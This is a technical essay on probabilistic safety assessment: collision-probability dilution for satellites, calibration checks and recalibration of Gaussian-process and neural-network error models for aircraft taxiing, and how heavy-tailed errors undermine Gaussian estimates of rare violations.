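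A confidence region can limit how often false statements receive high belief. Suppose a method produces regions that contain the true value in at least 99% of repetitions, and we assign 99% belief to any statement that holds everywhere in the region and zero to every other statement. A false statement can receive 99% belief only when the region misses the true value, which happens at most 1% of the time. If the region includes both collision and non-collision positions, "collision" and "no collision" both receive zero belief.

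For satellites, the resulting rule is to draw an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and manoeuvre if the gap between the ellipsoids is smaller than the objects' combined radius. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations in every direction has a 99.89% probability of containing the true position. The probability that at least one of the two ellipsoids misses its object is therefore at most 0.227%, even if the position errors are dependent. A collision can go undetected only in those cases, so the rule caps the collision rate at 0.227%. This assumes that a manoeuvre always works and that the position errors are Gaussian with the stated spreads and no bias. Under this rule, worse tracking enlarges the ellipsoids and so makes an alarm more likely.

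Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, suggest keeping a distribution but constructing it directly for the miss distance. Measurement errors in two dimensions make the estimated squared distance too large by 2S² on average, and spreading a Gaussian around the estimated position adds another 2S². In their example, R is 2, S is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5, but the true distance is 1.99, slightly less than R, so the satellites will collide. The Bayesian collision probability is about 5%. Their method, which corrects for how the estimated distance varies between data sets, gives a 22% confidence in collision. In repeated simulations, it assigned more than 95% to "no collision" in only about 5% of data sets, while the Bayesian method did so increasingly often as the noise increased.

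Martin and colleagues replied that this guarantee covers only one-sided statements. If the true distance is 2, the false statement "the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5" still tends to receive high confidence. They accept that satellite operators need only one-sided statements. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) concludes more generally that methods that output ordinary probabilities can guarantee reliability only for some statements.

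### The cost of more alarms

Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe the view of NASA's own conjunction analysts in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. The analysts agree that a low probability caused by poor tracking doesn't show that a satellite is safe, and they classify such cases as "no conclusion". They compare these cases to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but only because any two cars rarely are.

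But they don't think operators have to manoeuvre in such cases. Manoeuvres interrupt missions and can go wrong, for instance if a thruster sticks. They also estimate that about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. In a sample of about 11,000 conjunctions, the usual threshold required 48 manoeuvres two days before closest approach, and a rule based on 95% ellipses required 364.

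Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, found an even larger difference with ellipses of three standard deviations. For satellites at 600 to 800 km, this rule produced 75 to 90 alarms per spacecraft per year, compared with one or two under the usual threshold. They also counted cases where dilution might have changed the decision, because a smaller uncertainty with the same estimated miss distance would have pushed the probability over the threshold. There were 1 to 1.4 of these per spacecraft per year, few enough for operators to examine individually.

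A significance test offers a compromise. It assumes a direct hit and calculates the probability of an estimated separation at least as large as the observed one, which is exp(−D²/(2S²)). The approximation for P_c multiplies this probability by R²/(2S²), which is tiny when tracking is poor. This explains why, as *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) reports, the collision probability is systematically lower than the significance probability. An operator who manoeuvres whenever the significance probability is at least α detects a share 1 − α of direct hits, whatever the value of S. According to Morris and colleagues, setting α to 10⁻⁴ would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as now. With α set to 0.1, an operator would still detect 90% of direct hits, more than any of their three missions achieves on average.

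The number of worthwhile manoeuvres depends on the losses from collisions and manoeuvres. In the 10 km example, an operator who moved for every conjunction would make about 300,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided. Suppose the flat prior is right. If the loss from a collision is 10,000 times the loss from a manoeuvre, she should move whenever the collision probability exceeds 0.01%, which here means an estimated separation of less than about 600 m. If it is only 1,000 times as large, she should never move, because no reported probability reaches 0.1%. The losses then justify leaving the satellite where it is, but they do not justify claiming that the tracking data have shown it to be safe. When there is time, collecting more tracking data is often better than moving or ignoring the conjunction, because it reduces S.

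Martin argues that false confidence itself leads to losses. If an opponent offers bets on a false statement whenever the analyst gives it a high probability, the analyst will accept them and lose every time. However, the opponent first has to find a false statement, by knowledge or by luck. If the cases follow the analyst's prior and the opponent has no extra knowledge when choosing bets, the analyst doesn't lose money on average.

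### Error bounds have a bounded safe set

"No collision" means that the true position lies outside a small region, whereas an error bound requires the error to lie inside one, which reverses the effect of uncertainty. The table compares a 2 m error bound with an obstacle that an aircraft hits if its sideways distance from it is 2 m or less. All distributions are Gaussian.

| σ | Predicted error 0: probability that the bound is met | Predicted error 3 m: probability of a violation | Obstacle estimated straight ahead: probability of missing it |
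|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 99.99% | 97.7% | 0.01% |
| 1 m | 95.4% | 84.1% | 4.6% |
| 4 m | 38.3% | 70.4% | 61.7% |
| 20 m | 8.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| 200 m | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

In the second column, greater uncertainty always lowers the probability of safety, and each value is the highest that the model can output for that σ. Dilution still occurs, but it makes this probability too low, so the aircraft may stop unnecessarily.

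In the third column, the predicted error is 3 m, so the model predicts a violation. As σ grows from 0.5 m, more of the Gaussian falls inside the bound, and the violation probability drops to a minimum of about 68% near σ = 2.7 m before rising again as σ approaches 4 m. An engineer who required 95% certainty of a violation before stopping the aircraft would let it continue in some of these cases because the model was unsure. If she instead required 95% certainty of safety before continuing, the aircraft would stop in all of them, because the probability of meeting the bound is always below 50% when the predicted error is outside it.

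A false report of safety is also rare if μ is an unbiased measurement of the error. Suppose an independent sensor measures the network's error on each image, with readings that scatter around the true error with standard deviation σ. If the true error is exactly at the 2 m bound, Φ((b − μ)/σ) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of meeting the bound is always slightly lower than Φ((b − μ)/σ), so it reaches 95% in fewer than 5% of such cases, and even less often when the true error is larger.

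But the second model in the taxiing example predicts the error from similar images instead of measuring it. If it returned μ = 0 and σ = 0.6 m for every image, it would report a 99.91% probability of safety even for images that violate the bound. These probabilities would be calibrated if 0.09% of images violated the bound, but they wouldn't identify any of the violations. A bounded safe set ensures that high predictive uncertainty lowers the reported probability of safety, but it doesn't help with failures on familiar images.

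The last column has the same problem as the satellites. With σ = 20 m, the computed probability of missing the obstacle is at least 92%, wherever the obstacle is. The engineer can avoid this by using an error bound instead. At σ = 20 m, the estimated distance is within 51.5 m of the true distance with 99% probability. She can require the estimated distance to exceed 53.5 m, the sum of this bound and the 2 m needed to clear the obstacle. An obstacle estimated to be straight ahead fails this test, and a larger σ makes the test harder to pass. The ellipsoid rule works the same way, and so does Ruchkin and colleagues' safety proof for an underwater vehicle, which assumes a bound on the error of the obstacle distance.

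## How can stated probabilities be checked against observed errors?

To check a stated probability, an engineer needs images with known true positions that neither the camera network nor the second model has used. One image is not enough, because even a 5 m error on an image with a 99.9% probability of meeting the 2 m bound could be bad luck. With many images, she can check whether the stated probabilities agree with how often the errors met the bound. Statisticians call this agreement calibration.

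Stated probabilities can't be checked on the training images, because a Gaussian process without a noise term passes exactly through its training data. Pion and Vazquez (2025) note in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* that its intervals therefore contain the true value for every training image, at every confidence level, however bad the model is.

### Coverage at several levels

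The simplest check is to choose a probability, such as 90%, and calculate for each test image the interval that should contain the error with that probability. For a Gaussian, this interval is μ ± 1.645σ. If well under 90% of the actual errors fall inside their intervals, the predicted distributions are too narrow.

The check should cover several probability levels, because a model's stated probabilities can be accurate at one level but not at another. In the taxiing study, 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation, as expected for a normal distribution, but only 91% fell within two, where about 95% should have.

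Observed coverage also varies by chance. With 1,000 independent test images, the observed coverage of a correct 95% interval has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Successive frames from one taxi run are far from independent. If the errors are nearly identical within each group of ten frames, 1,000 frames provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises to 2.2 points. At a level of 99.9%, even 1,000 independent images should contain only about one miss, so the check can hardly distinguish a good model from a bad one.

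### Where each error falls in its predicted distribution

The probability integral transform (PIT) covers all levels at once. For each test image, the engineer calculates the probability that the predicted distribution gave to errors no larger than the one observed:

u = Φ((e − μ)/σ)

If μ is 0.3 m, σ is 0.6 m and the error turns out to be 1.2 m, then u = Φ(1.5) = 0.93, meaning that the predicted probability of a smaller error was 93%. If the predicted distributions are right, 20% of errors fall below the 20th percentile of their predicted distributions, and likewise for every other percentile. The values of u are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat.

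Departures from a flat histogram help identify the fault. If every stated σ is half the true one, 26% of the values land in the lowest tenth and 26% in the highest, so the histogram is U-shaped. If every stated σ is double the true one, each of those tenths gets 0.5% and the histogram has a hump in the middle. A bias piles up values at one end. Coverage alone can miss bias because it counts misses on both sides of the interval together.

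Pion and Vazquez summarise the histogram with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the share of values below u and u itself. This distance works well as an overall measure but poorly for rare violations. If the stated violation probability is 0.1% and the true one is 1%, each split equally between the two sides, the gap at the bound is less than half a percentage point. With 1,000 test images, chance alone produces a largest gap of more than four points one time in 20.

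### Checking at the bound itself

A requirement concerns one event, |e| ≤ b, and the engineer can check its probability directly. She calculates P(|e| ≤ b) for every test image, groups images with similar values, and compares the expected and actual numbers of violations in each group. The table shows an invented result for 10,000 images.

| Stated probability of meeting the bound | Images | Expected violations | Observed violations |
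|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99.9% | 6,000 | 3 | 14 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2,500 | 10 | 19 |
| 95% to 99% | 1,000 | 25 | 31 |
| Below 95% | 500 | 60 | 41 |
| All | 10,000 | 98 | 105 |

The totals agree well, but the top row has almost five times as many violations as expected. If the images are independent, chance would produce 14 or more violations there only about three times in a million. The top two rows also matter most in use. If the aircraft continues whenever the stated probability is at least 99%, it will continue on the images in the top two rows, where the engineer expected 13 violations and found 33.

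A distribution can pass this check despite being wrong near its centre, which does no harm if only the bound matters. But most of the check's evidence comes from violations, which is a weakness when few are expected. A group with 0.1 expected violations will probably contain none, even if violations are several times more likely than stated.

### A correct average can hide a dangerous condition

Suppose 99% of errors are within the bound in clear weather and 81% in fog, and half the test images come from each condition. Overall, 90% are within the bound. If the model gives every image a 90% probability of meeting the bound, grouping the images by stated probability puts them all in one group, where the observed frequency matches the stated 90%. But in fog, the probability of violating the bound is 19%, almost double the stated 10%.

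The average also depends on the proportion of foggy images. If only a tenth of the test images were foggy, 97.2% of all errors would be within the bound, although the network would be just as bad in fog. If nine in ten were foggy, the share would be 82.8%. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the particular collection of inputs.

To find the problem, the engineer has to group images by something other than their stated probability, such as weather, time of day or position across the runway. With 100 images from each condition, she would expect ten violations in each and find about one in clear weather and 19 in fog. With only ten foggy images, she would expect one and find about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so finer groups need more data. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If she tests 20 groups at the 5% significance level, one will fail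 on average even if the model is perfectly calibrated. She can also only test groups that she has thought of and recorded.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a second model gives clear images a 99% probability of meeting the bound and foggy images 81%. Both models are calibrated over the whole test set, but the aircraft can use only the second model's probabilities to decide when to stop. The second model's forecasts are sharper. The sharpness of a predictive distribution is how concentrated it is.

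A model can pass a PIT check and still be absurd. In an example from Pion and Vazquez, the true function has the same value c everywhere. Inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one the model predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x). At x = 0.975, for instance, the predicted mean is 1.96 too high. The PIT value is

u = Φ(c − c − Φ⁻¹(x)) = 1 − x

which is perfectly uniform because x is. The model overestimates at some inputs and underestimates at others in just the right proportions, and has learned nothing about a function that never changes.

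Proper scoring rules measure calibration and sharpness together. One such rule, the log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. Its long-run average is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. In the fog example, the model that always gives 90% averages 0.325, and the one that distinguishes the conditions averages 0.271. Valentin and colleagues trained their runway-corner network on the continuous version of this score.

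An average score barely reflects errors in the probability of rare violations. If the true violation probability is 0.1% and the model gives 0.01%, the log score gets worse by only 0.0014. A designer who compared models on score alone could easily choose one that understates the risk tenfold because it predicts slightly better elsewhere. Pion and Vazquez mention scoring rules that give more weight to the tails for such cases.

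### Why Gaussian processes are often miscalibrated

The formula for a Gaussian process's predictive variance contains the training inputs but not the values observed there. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) points out that two very different functions observed at the same inputs would get intervals of the same width. The network's errors can affect σ only through the settings of the covariance function, which engineers usually fit by maximum likelihood and then treat as known.

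Overestimating the length-scale ℓ can make the stated violation probability much too low. In the earlier example with a single training image, suppose the new image lies one length-scale away. With the correct ℓ, its error has a predicted mean of 0.49 m and a σ of 0.80 m, and the probability of violating a 2 m bound is 2.9%. If the fitting procedure returns double the correct ℓ, the model treats the two images as more alike than they are. The mean rises to 0.71 m, σ falls to 0.47 m, and the stated violation probability falls to 0.3%.

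Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, studied how the fitted length-scale ℓ changes as exact observations of a fixed function accumulate. They considered the squared exponential covariance function with one input variable. For some very smooth functions, the estimate grows without limit. If the function has no frequencies above some maximum, the estimate grows at least as fast as a constant times √(log n), where n is the number of observations. Choosing ℓ by cross-validation, which scores predictions of left-out observations, leads to the same behaviour. This growth is very slow, and it doesn't prove that the intervals are too narrow, since a long length-scale may be appropriate for a very smooth function. But it gives reason to doubt that ℓ will converge to one correct value with enough data. For noisy data,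 Hadji and Szabó proved that the intervals are severely overconfident for many functions.

Fitting only the overall scale s is safer. For N exact observations E, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

s = √(EᵀK⁻¹E / N)

where K holds the correlations between the training inputs. If the function is rougher than the covariance function implies, s increases and widens the intervals. Karvonen and colleagues proved that this adjustment limits the damage. In the worst case, the ratio of the actual error to the stated σ grows in proportion to √N, so 100 times as much data can make the model at most about ten times as overconfident. With a fixed scale, the overconfidence can grow much faster. The result is only an upper limit, and their numerical tests suggested that it is too pessimistic. For some sufficiently smooth functions, the intervals even end up too wide. The proof doesn't extend to fitting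 the length-scale as well, which is what engineers normally do.

A wrong noise model can make intervals miss too often at one confidence level but not at others. In *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, Papadopoulos (2023) first generated data from a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise and gave the model the correct settings, and its intervals had the right coverage. He then gave each observation a 10% chance of being an outlier, with a noise standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, and fitted the settings by maximum likelihood. The 90% and 95% intervals still missed about as often as they should, or less, but the 99% intervals missed more than twice as often as they should.

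The mixture of ordinary and outlying noise has a variance of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so a Gaussian fitted to it has a standard deviation of 0.33. Outliers often fall outside this Gaussian's intervals, but ordinary observations almost never do. If we ignore uncertainty about the function itself, the 90% interval misses 5.9% of observations, the 95% interval misses 5.2% and the 99% interval misses 4.0%. The engineer would find the 90% interval too wide, the 95% interval about right and the 99% interval too narrow, since it misses four times as often as it should.

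### How often the intervals miss on real data

Papadopoulos then tested ordinary Gaussian processes on four public data sets: house prices in 506 areas of Boston, the fuel consumption of 392 cars, the performance of 209 computer processors, and 167 measurements of a servo mechanism. He divided each data set into ten parts, predicted each part from the other nine, and repeated the process ten times with new random divisions. The ranges below cover five covariance functions.

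| Data set | 90% intervals missed | 95% intervals missed | 99% intervals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 7.8–8.7% | 5.0–5.4% | 2.7–2.9% |
| Car fuel consumption | 8.5–8.7% | 5.3–5.5% | 2.6–2.7% |
| Processor performance | 11.5–13.5% | 8.6–9.4% | 5.4–5.6% |
| Servo mechanism | 7.9–9.8% | 6.2–7.7% | 3.8–5.0% |

The first two rows closely resemble the outlier simulation's results. Someone who checked only the 95% intervals would have passed both models, although their 99% intervals missed almost three times as often as they should. The choice among the five covariance functions made little difference at the 99% level, which suggests that the Gaussian shape of the predictions was a larger problem.

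Ruusmann's bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Gaussi protsesside usaldusvahemik* (2018), reports a larger but less controlled experiment with 6,651 Gaussian process models trained on data about ship engines, bicycle rentals and white wine. Most models predicted one column of a data set from one or two others, using 1,000 training cases. On average, the 95% intervals contained 93.4% of the true values. About 62% of the models had significantly low coverage according to a binomial test, though Ruusmann calls this use of the test naive because errors on similar inputs are not independent. The models also share three data sets, so they provide much less evidence than 6,651 independent models would.

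Coverage averaged 93.4% but varied widely. When the model predicted wine quality from all the other columns, coverage was below 95% in all 33 attempts and only 9 or 10% in four of them. Ruusmann suspects that the search for the best settings may have become stuck. In other cases, the intervals contained every true value, typically because the inputs determined the output exactly, as when the model predicted total rentals from the numbers of casual and registered riders.

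Ruusmann also split the inputs of 700 single-input models into ten ranges and calculated the coverage in each. Coverage was furthest from 95% near the ends, where the models were more often overconfident. She had expected the intervals there to be too wide, since a Gaussian process usually widens its intervals away from its data. An error model with this fault would be overconfident when an aircraft is near the edge of the runway, where a mistake matters most.

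### Recalibration

If a check reveals miscalibration, the engineer can use the test errors to correct the stated probabilities. The simplest correction multiplies every σ by the same factor. A more flexible one fits a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. For example, if 91% of errors fall within the nominal 95% intervals, she relabels those as 91% intervals and uses wider ones for 95%.

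Pion and Vazquez adjust the shape of the distribution as well as its width. They leave out each observation in turn, predict it from the others, and divide the error by the predicted σ. They then fit a generalised normal distribution to these standardised errors r, with a density proportional to

exp(−(|r|/λ)^β)

Here λ sets the width of the distribution and β sets how heavy its tails are. Setting β = 2 gives a Gaussian, and β = 1 gives a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The fitted distribution replaces Φ in the formula for the probability of meeting the bound, while μ and σ do not change. For a bound three standard deviations either side of the centre, a Laplace distribution gives a violation probability of 1.4%, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

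Because λ and β are uncertain, Pion and Vazquez calculate a range of plausible pairs and propose choosing a cautious one, such as a pair with a larger variance than 90% of the others. In their experiments on test functions, this 90% setting balanced coverage and interval width well, while less cautious settings produced intervals that were too narrow. The best setting varied between functions.

Fitting and recalibrating a model on the same observations can bias the result, but holding some back for recalibration makes the model less accurate. Pion and Vazquez show this with another of their methods, based on conformal prediction, using 120 observations of a function with six inputs. When they fitted the model's settings on half the observations and predicted from the other half, the typical prediction error rose from 0.22 to 0.48 and calibration did not improve.

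The held-back data may also be too few to correct the tails. Papadopoulos tried four recalibration methods, each using a quarter of the training data. With three, the 99% intervals still missed the true value between 1.7% and 3.8% of the time. The fourth returned infinitely wide 99% intervals on every data set. For the Boston data, it had only about 114 errors, too few to locate the value that one error in 200 exceeds.

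More data would not fix a model that gives the same probability to situations with different risks. Suppose it gives every image a 95% probability of meeting the bound, when the true figures are again 99% in clear weather and 81% in fog. Recalibration on an equal mix changes every 95% to 90%. This corrects the average, but the probability is still too high for fog and is now further from the true figure for clear weather. A curve whose only input is the stated probability must adjust equal probabilities equally. The generalised normal fit has the same limitation, since it applies one shape and one width correction to all inputs. To separate the two conditions, the engineer has to include information about the weather in the correction and fit it to enough test errors from each.

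Distribution shift can also make a good correction useless. Suppose a neural network returns its own σ. In clear weather it returns 0.5 m, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 m, so the engineer multiplies every σ by 1.2. When the network first encounters fog, it returns 0.6 m, which the correction raises to 0.72 m, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The recalibrated probability of violating a 2 m bound is then 0.5%, while the true probability is 18%. No check on the clear-weather images could have revealed this error, because the correction was exactly right for them.

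## How far can a Gaussian assumption mislead when violations must be rare?

A violation probability can be badly wrong even when the model's mean and standard deviation are correct, because the probability also depends on the shape of the distribution. The table gives the probability of violating the 2 m bound under five assumptions about the errors, with a predicted mean error of zero. The stated σ is 1 m in the middle column, which puts the bound two standard deviations away, and 0.5 m in the last column, which puts it four standard deviations away.

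| Assumption about the errors | Bound at two stated σ | Bound at four stated σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.6% | 0.0063% |
| Student t with five degrees of freedom, same variance | 4.9% | 0.36% |
| Gaussian, but the true σ is 25% larger | 11% | 0.14% |
| Any distribution with a single peak | at most 11% | at most 2.8% |
| Any distribution at all | at most 25% | at most 6.25% |

The Student t distribution, used earlier to correct for small samples, here models errors that have heavy tails no matter how many of them the engineer has measured. Its violation probability is almost the same as the Gaussian's at two standard deviations, but 56 times as high at four and nearly 300,000 times as high at six. Accurate 95% intervals, like some of those in Papadopoulos's tests, are therefore little evidence of an accurate tail.

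An error in σ matters more than the distribution's shape at two standard deviations, but less at four. Recalibrating σ therefore works well for moderate probabilities but poorly for very small ones.

The last row of the table comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If a share p of the errors lies at least kσ from the mean, those errors contribute at least pk²σ² to the variance. The whole variance is σ², so p can be at most 1/k². Errors reach this limit at k = 4 only if 15 in 16 are exactly zero and the rest are exactly 2 m in size, a pattern that real errors rarely follow. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality applies only to distributions with a single peak, which excludes such cases and lowers the limit to 4/(9k²) for k above about 1.63. The worst case at k = 4 is still odd, with 11 in 12 errors at zero and the others spread evenly between −3 m and 3 m.

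Both limits are too loose for most designs. To guarantee that errors exceed a 2 m bound at most 0.01% of the time, a designer needs a σ of at most 51 cm if the errors are Gaussian, 3 cm if she assumes only that their distribution has a single peak, and 2 cm if she assumes nothing about its shape. Both limits also require the true σ. If the true σ is 25% larger than the stated one, the single-peak limit at four stated standard deviations rises from 2.8% to 4.3%.

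### Where heavy tails come from

The usual argument for a Gaussian is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent errors of similar size is approximately Gaussian. As the number of errors grows, the approximation becomes accurate near the mean before it does in the tails. Suppose an error is the sum of 30 independent parts, each with the same exponential distribution. The sum lies more than two standard deviations above its mean 3.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a Gaussian. It lies more than four standard deviations above its mean 0.039% of the time, compared with 0.0032% for a Gaussian. The absolute difference is much smaller at four standard deviations, but the true probability is 12 times the Gaussian one.

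Mixtures of easy and hard conditions are probably a more common cause. Suppose 95% of images are clear, with Gaussian errors and a σ of 0.4 m, and 5% are foggy, with Gaussian errors and a σ of 1.4 m. The overall standard deviation is 0.5 m. If the model predicts a σ of 0.5 m for every image, 3.6% of errors exceed two standard deviations, which is fewer than under a Gaussian. But 0.77% exceed four, about 120 times the Gaussian figure, and nearly all of these come from foggy images. Errors are Gaussian within each condition, so a model that predicted the correct σ for each condition would have no tail problem.

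Real prediction errors can have this structure. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined two networks that predict the paths of road users, on three driving data sets. On a logarithmic scale, the errors fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, one low-risk and one high-risk. The high-risk share ranged from 5.9% to 42.3%, depending on the network and the data set. The active component also changed over time within driving scenes, so large errors would tend to come in runs.

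A third cause is a nonlinear relationship between the Gaussian quantity and the quantity that the requirement limits. Suppose a runway appears 20 pixels wide in an image, with a Gaussian uncertainty (σ) of 2 pixels, and this width corresponds to a distance of 2 km. Distance is inversely proportional to apparent width. A linear approximation around 20 pixels gives a σ of 200 m for the distance, and a 0.0063% probability of an error above 800 m. The exact probability is 0.21%, almost entirely because the runway may be further away than estimated. For errors above 400 m, the linear approximation gives 4.6% and the exact calculation gives 5.4%.

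Bruvik and colleagues use a linear approximation of this kind to convert errors in runway corner coordinates into errors in an aircraft's position. They treat any departure from Gaussian corner errors as a fault, which is reasonable if faults are rare and distinct. But if the errors in a corner coordinate followed the Student t distribution in the table, about 20 in 10,000 would lie beyond the limit of 4.56 standard deviations used for ordinary noise, far more than the one in 10,000 allowed for faults.

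The training objective can also produce heavy tails. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, studied networks that locate points on objects in images, such as a person's joints or the corners of a runway. For a single point with an error of size r, the usual loss is

1 − exp(−r²/(2c²))

where c depends on the size of the object and the type of point. This loss levels off for large errors, so training does little to reduce them. The pull on an error of size 4c is only about 0.2% of the pull on an error of size c. Klushyn and colleagues also list hidden points, objects cut off by the edge of the image, ambiguous cases and labelling mistakes as causes of heavy tails. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a Student t distribution described the errors better than a Gaussian.

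The last cause is an approximation in the Bayesian calculation. For large neural networks, averaging exactly over all plausible parameter values takes too much computation, so designers often replace the posterior distribution of the parameters with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation centres this Gaussian on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there, which does not depend on the tails. If the posterior is a Student t with five degrees of freedom, the approximation has only half the true variance. For a bound four of the approximation's standard deviations from the peak, it gives a violation probability of 0.0063%, when the correct figure is about 1.5%.

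Variational approximations choose the best-fitting member of a simple family, often one that treats the parameters as independent. The result tends to be too narrow, because the usual measure of fit penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none more heavily than leaving out plausible values. Suppose two parameters each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best-fitting independent Gaussian gives each a standard deviation of 0.44, and so gives both their sum and their difference a standard deviation of 0.62. The true values are 1.95 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference, so the approximation understates the uncertainty of a prediction that depends on the sum and overstates it for one that depends on the difference.

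### Five-sigma disagreements in science

Scientists also state standard uncertainties for their results, and we can check these uncertainties by comparing repeated measurements of the same quantity. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) collects 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. It divides the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors Gaussian, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than two combined standard uncertainties and about one in two million by more than five.

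In medicine, 18% of pairs differed by more than two units, which is four times the Gaussian value, and 2% differed by more than five, which is about 35,000 times the Gaussian value. The comparisons between laboratories were worse, with 12% of pairs differing by more than five units, even though these laboratories did not know each other's results or what value to expect. Student t distributions with roughly two to three degrees of freedom fitted the data reasonably well, and their tails are much heavier than those of the t distribution in the table.

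Bailey attributes large disagreements mainly to mistakes and unanticipated effects. For instance, electric current leaking from a local railway slightly affected measurements at a particle collider near Geneva during its first five years, and no researcher had included this effect in the uncertainty. An engineer's model of a camera network similarly omits some effects, but the exact frequencies of large disagreements don't apply to it, because comparing laboratories is different from predicting one network's errors.

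### Predicting drivers on German motorways

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) tested the Gaussian assumption at small probabilities. A self-driving car's planner often calculates a region that should contain another car's path with probability 1 − δ, then keeps the car out of that region. Published methods set δ to 0.001 or more. If δ is 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, a violation occurs about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimated that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷ and argued that autonomous cars need about 10⁻⁸.

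Cheng and colleagues used highD, a set of car trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. They cut these into ten-second pieces, with the first two seconds as the input and the other eight as the path to predict. They made the task as easy as they could. Every test case had close matches in the training data, with similar surrounding traffic and almost the same first two seconds. The models were also given the lane the car would end up in. Because a real planner keeps updating its predictions, they counted a violation only if the car left the predicted region within a two-second planning horizon.

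Even so, the best-fitting Gaussian was usable only for δ of about 0.01 or more. Below that, the observed number of violations differed greatly from the expected number. Cheng and colleagues report that learned models often misjudged rare events by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better at small δ. A "noisy rational" model, which assumes that drivers choose nearly optimal paths, reduces to a Gaussian in this setting and so has the same problem.

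Widening the region also takes space from other cars. At five standard deviations (a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷), it already extended into the neighbouring lanes, leaving little room to drive alongside.

Quantile regression and scenario optimisation assume no particular distribution shape. Quantile regression looks for the smallest tube that contains a chosen share of the training paths. It was much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1 but quickly got worse below that, because few training paths lie outside the tube when δ is small. The smallest δ it could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend continued, reaching 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving, comparable to the roughly 5 trillion that all vehicles in the United States covered in 2018. Scenario optimisation, which draws a tube around all the observed paths, was conservative: the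 observed violation rate was about 5%, against 14% expected. With 40,000 paths, it brought δ down only to about 10⁻⁴.

To separate the effect of the distribution's shape from that of limited data, Cheng and colleagues fitted Gaussians to 10,000 artificial points and tested them on 10 million more from the same source. When the source was Gaussian, the fit predicted rare violations very well. When they added evenly distributed noise, violations were much rarer than predicted. With unevenly distributed noise, violations were more than ten times as common as predicted at small δ, and extra training data did not help.

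When the assumed shape was right, the simulation by Cheng and colleagues reached small δ with only 10,000 points. Their conclusion that no other method is likely to scale better, for which they cite a mathematical lower bound on the data needed, is therefore too broad. In practice, though, it is hard to know whether the assumed shape is right. A violation in their study is less serious than a collision, because a car can leave its predicted region without hitting anything.

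### Tests on newer predictors

Prediction networks have improved in the five years since the highD study, but many still return Gaussians. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested several such networks that predict where pedestrians will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. In two dimensions, the ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions. The table shows the actual percentages, averaged over four sets of recordings, for one network, Social-LSTM, trained in three ways.

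| Training objective | Inside 1σ (should be 39%) | Inside 2σ (should be 86%) | Inside 3σ (should be 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log-likelihood | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| Extra penalty on errors measured in standard deviations | 74% | 92% | 96% |
| New objective that matches the Gaussian frequencies | 48% | 83% | 94% |

With standard training, the inner ellipse contained too many positions and the outer one too few, as expected with heavy tails. About 11% of positions lay outside three standard deviations, when 1% should have. The extra penalty reduced this to 4% but made the inner ellipse far too wide. The new objective trains the network specifically to reproduce the Gaussian frequencies, but 6% of positions still fell outside the outer ellipse. One of the four data sets was so small that the network overfitted it, but the average excess outside the outer ellipse remains when that data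 set is excluded. These networks were already unreliable at the 1% level, where Cheng and colleagues had found that a Gaussian might still be adequate. However, the tasks differ, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately made theirs easy.

### When a Gaussian is good enough

Many decisions don't depend on the far tail. If the aircraft stops when the violation probability reaches 5%, it makes little difference whether errors are Gaussian or follow the Student t distribution in the first table. The 30% threshold in the taxiing study is even less sensitive to the tail. At these thresholds, an accurate σ for each image matters more than the shape of the tail.

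A Gaussian can also be adequate for larger deviations if the error is the sum of many independent parts, none of which can be large. The sum of 12 independent errors, each spread evenly over the same range, exceeds four standard deviations about a quarter as often as a Gaussian does, so assuming a Gaussian is conservative here. Careful measurement also helps. Bailey found that measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories had much lighter tails, close to those of a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. But even that distribution exceeds five units about 900 times as often as a Gaussian does.

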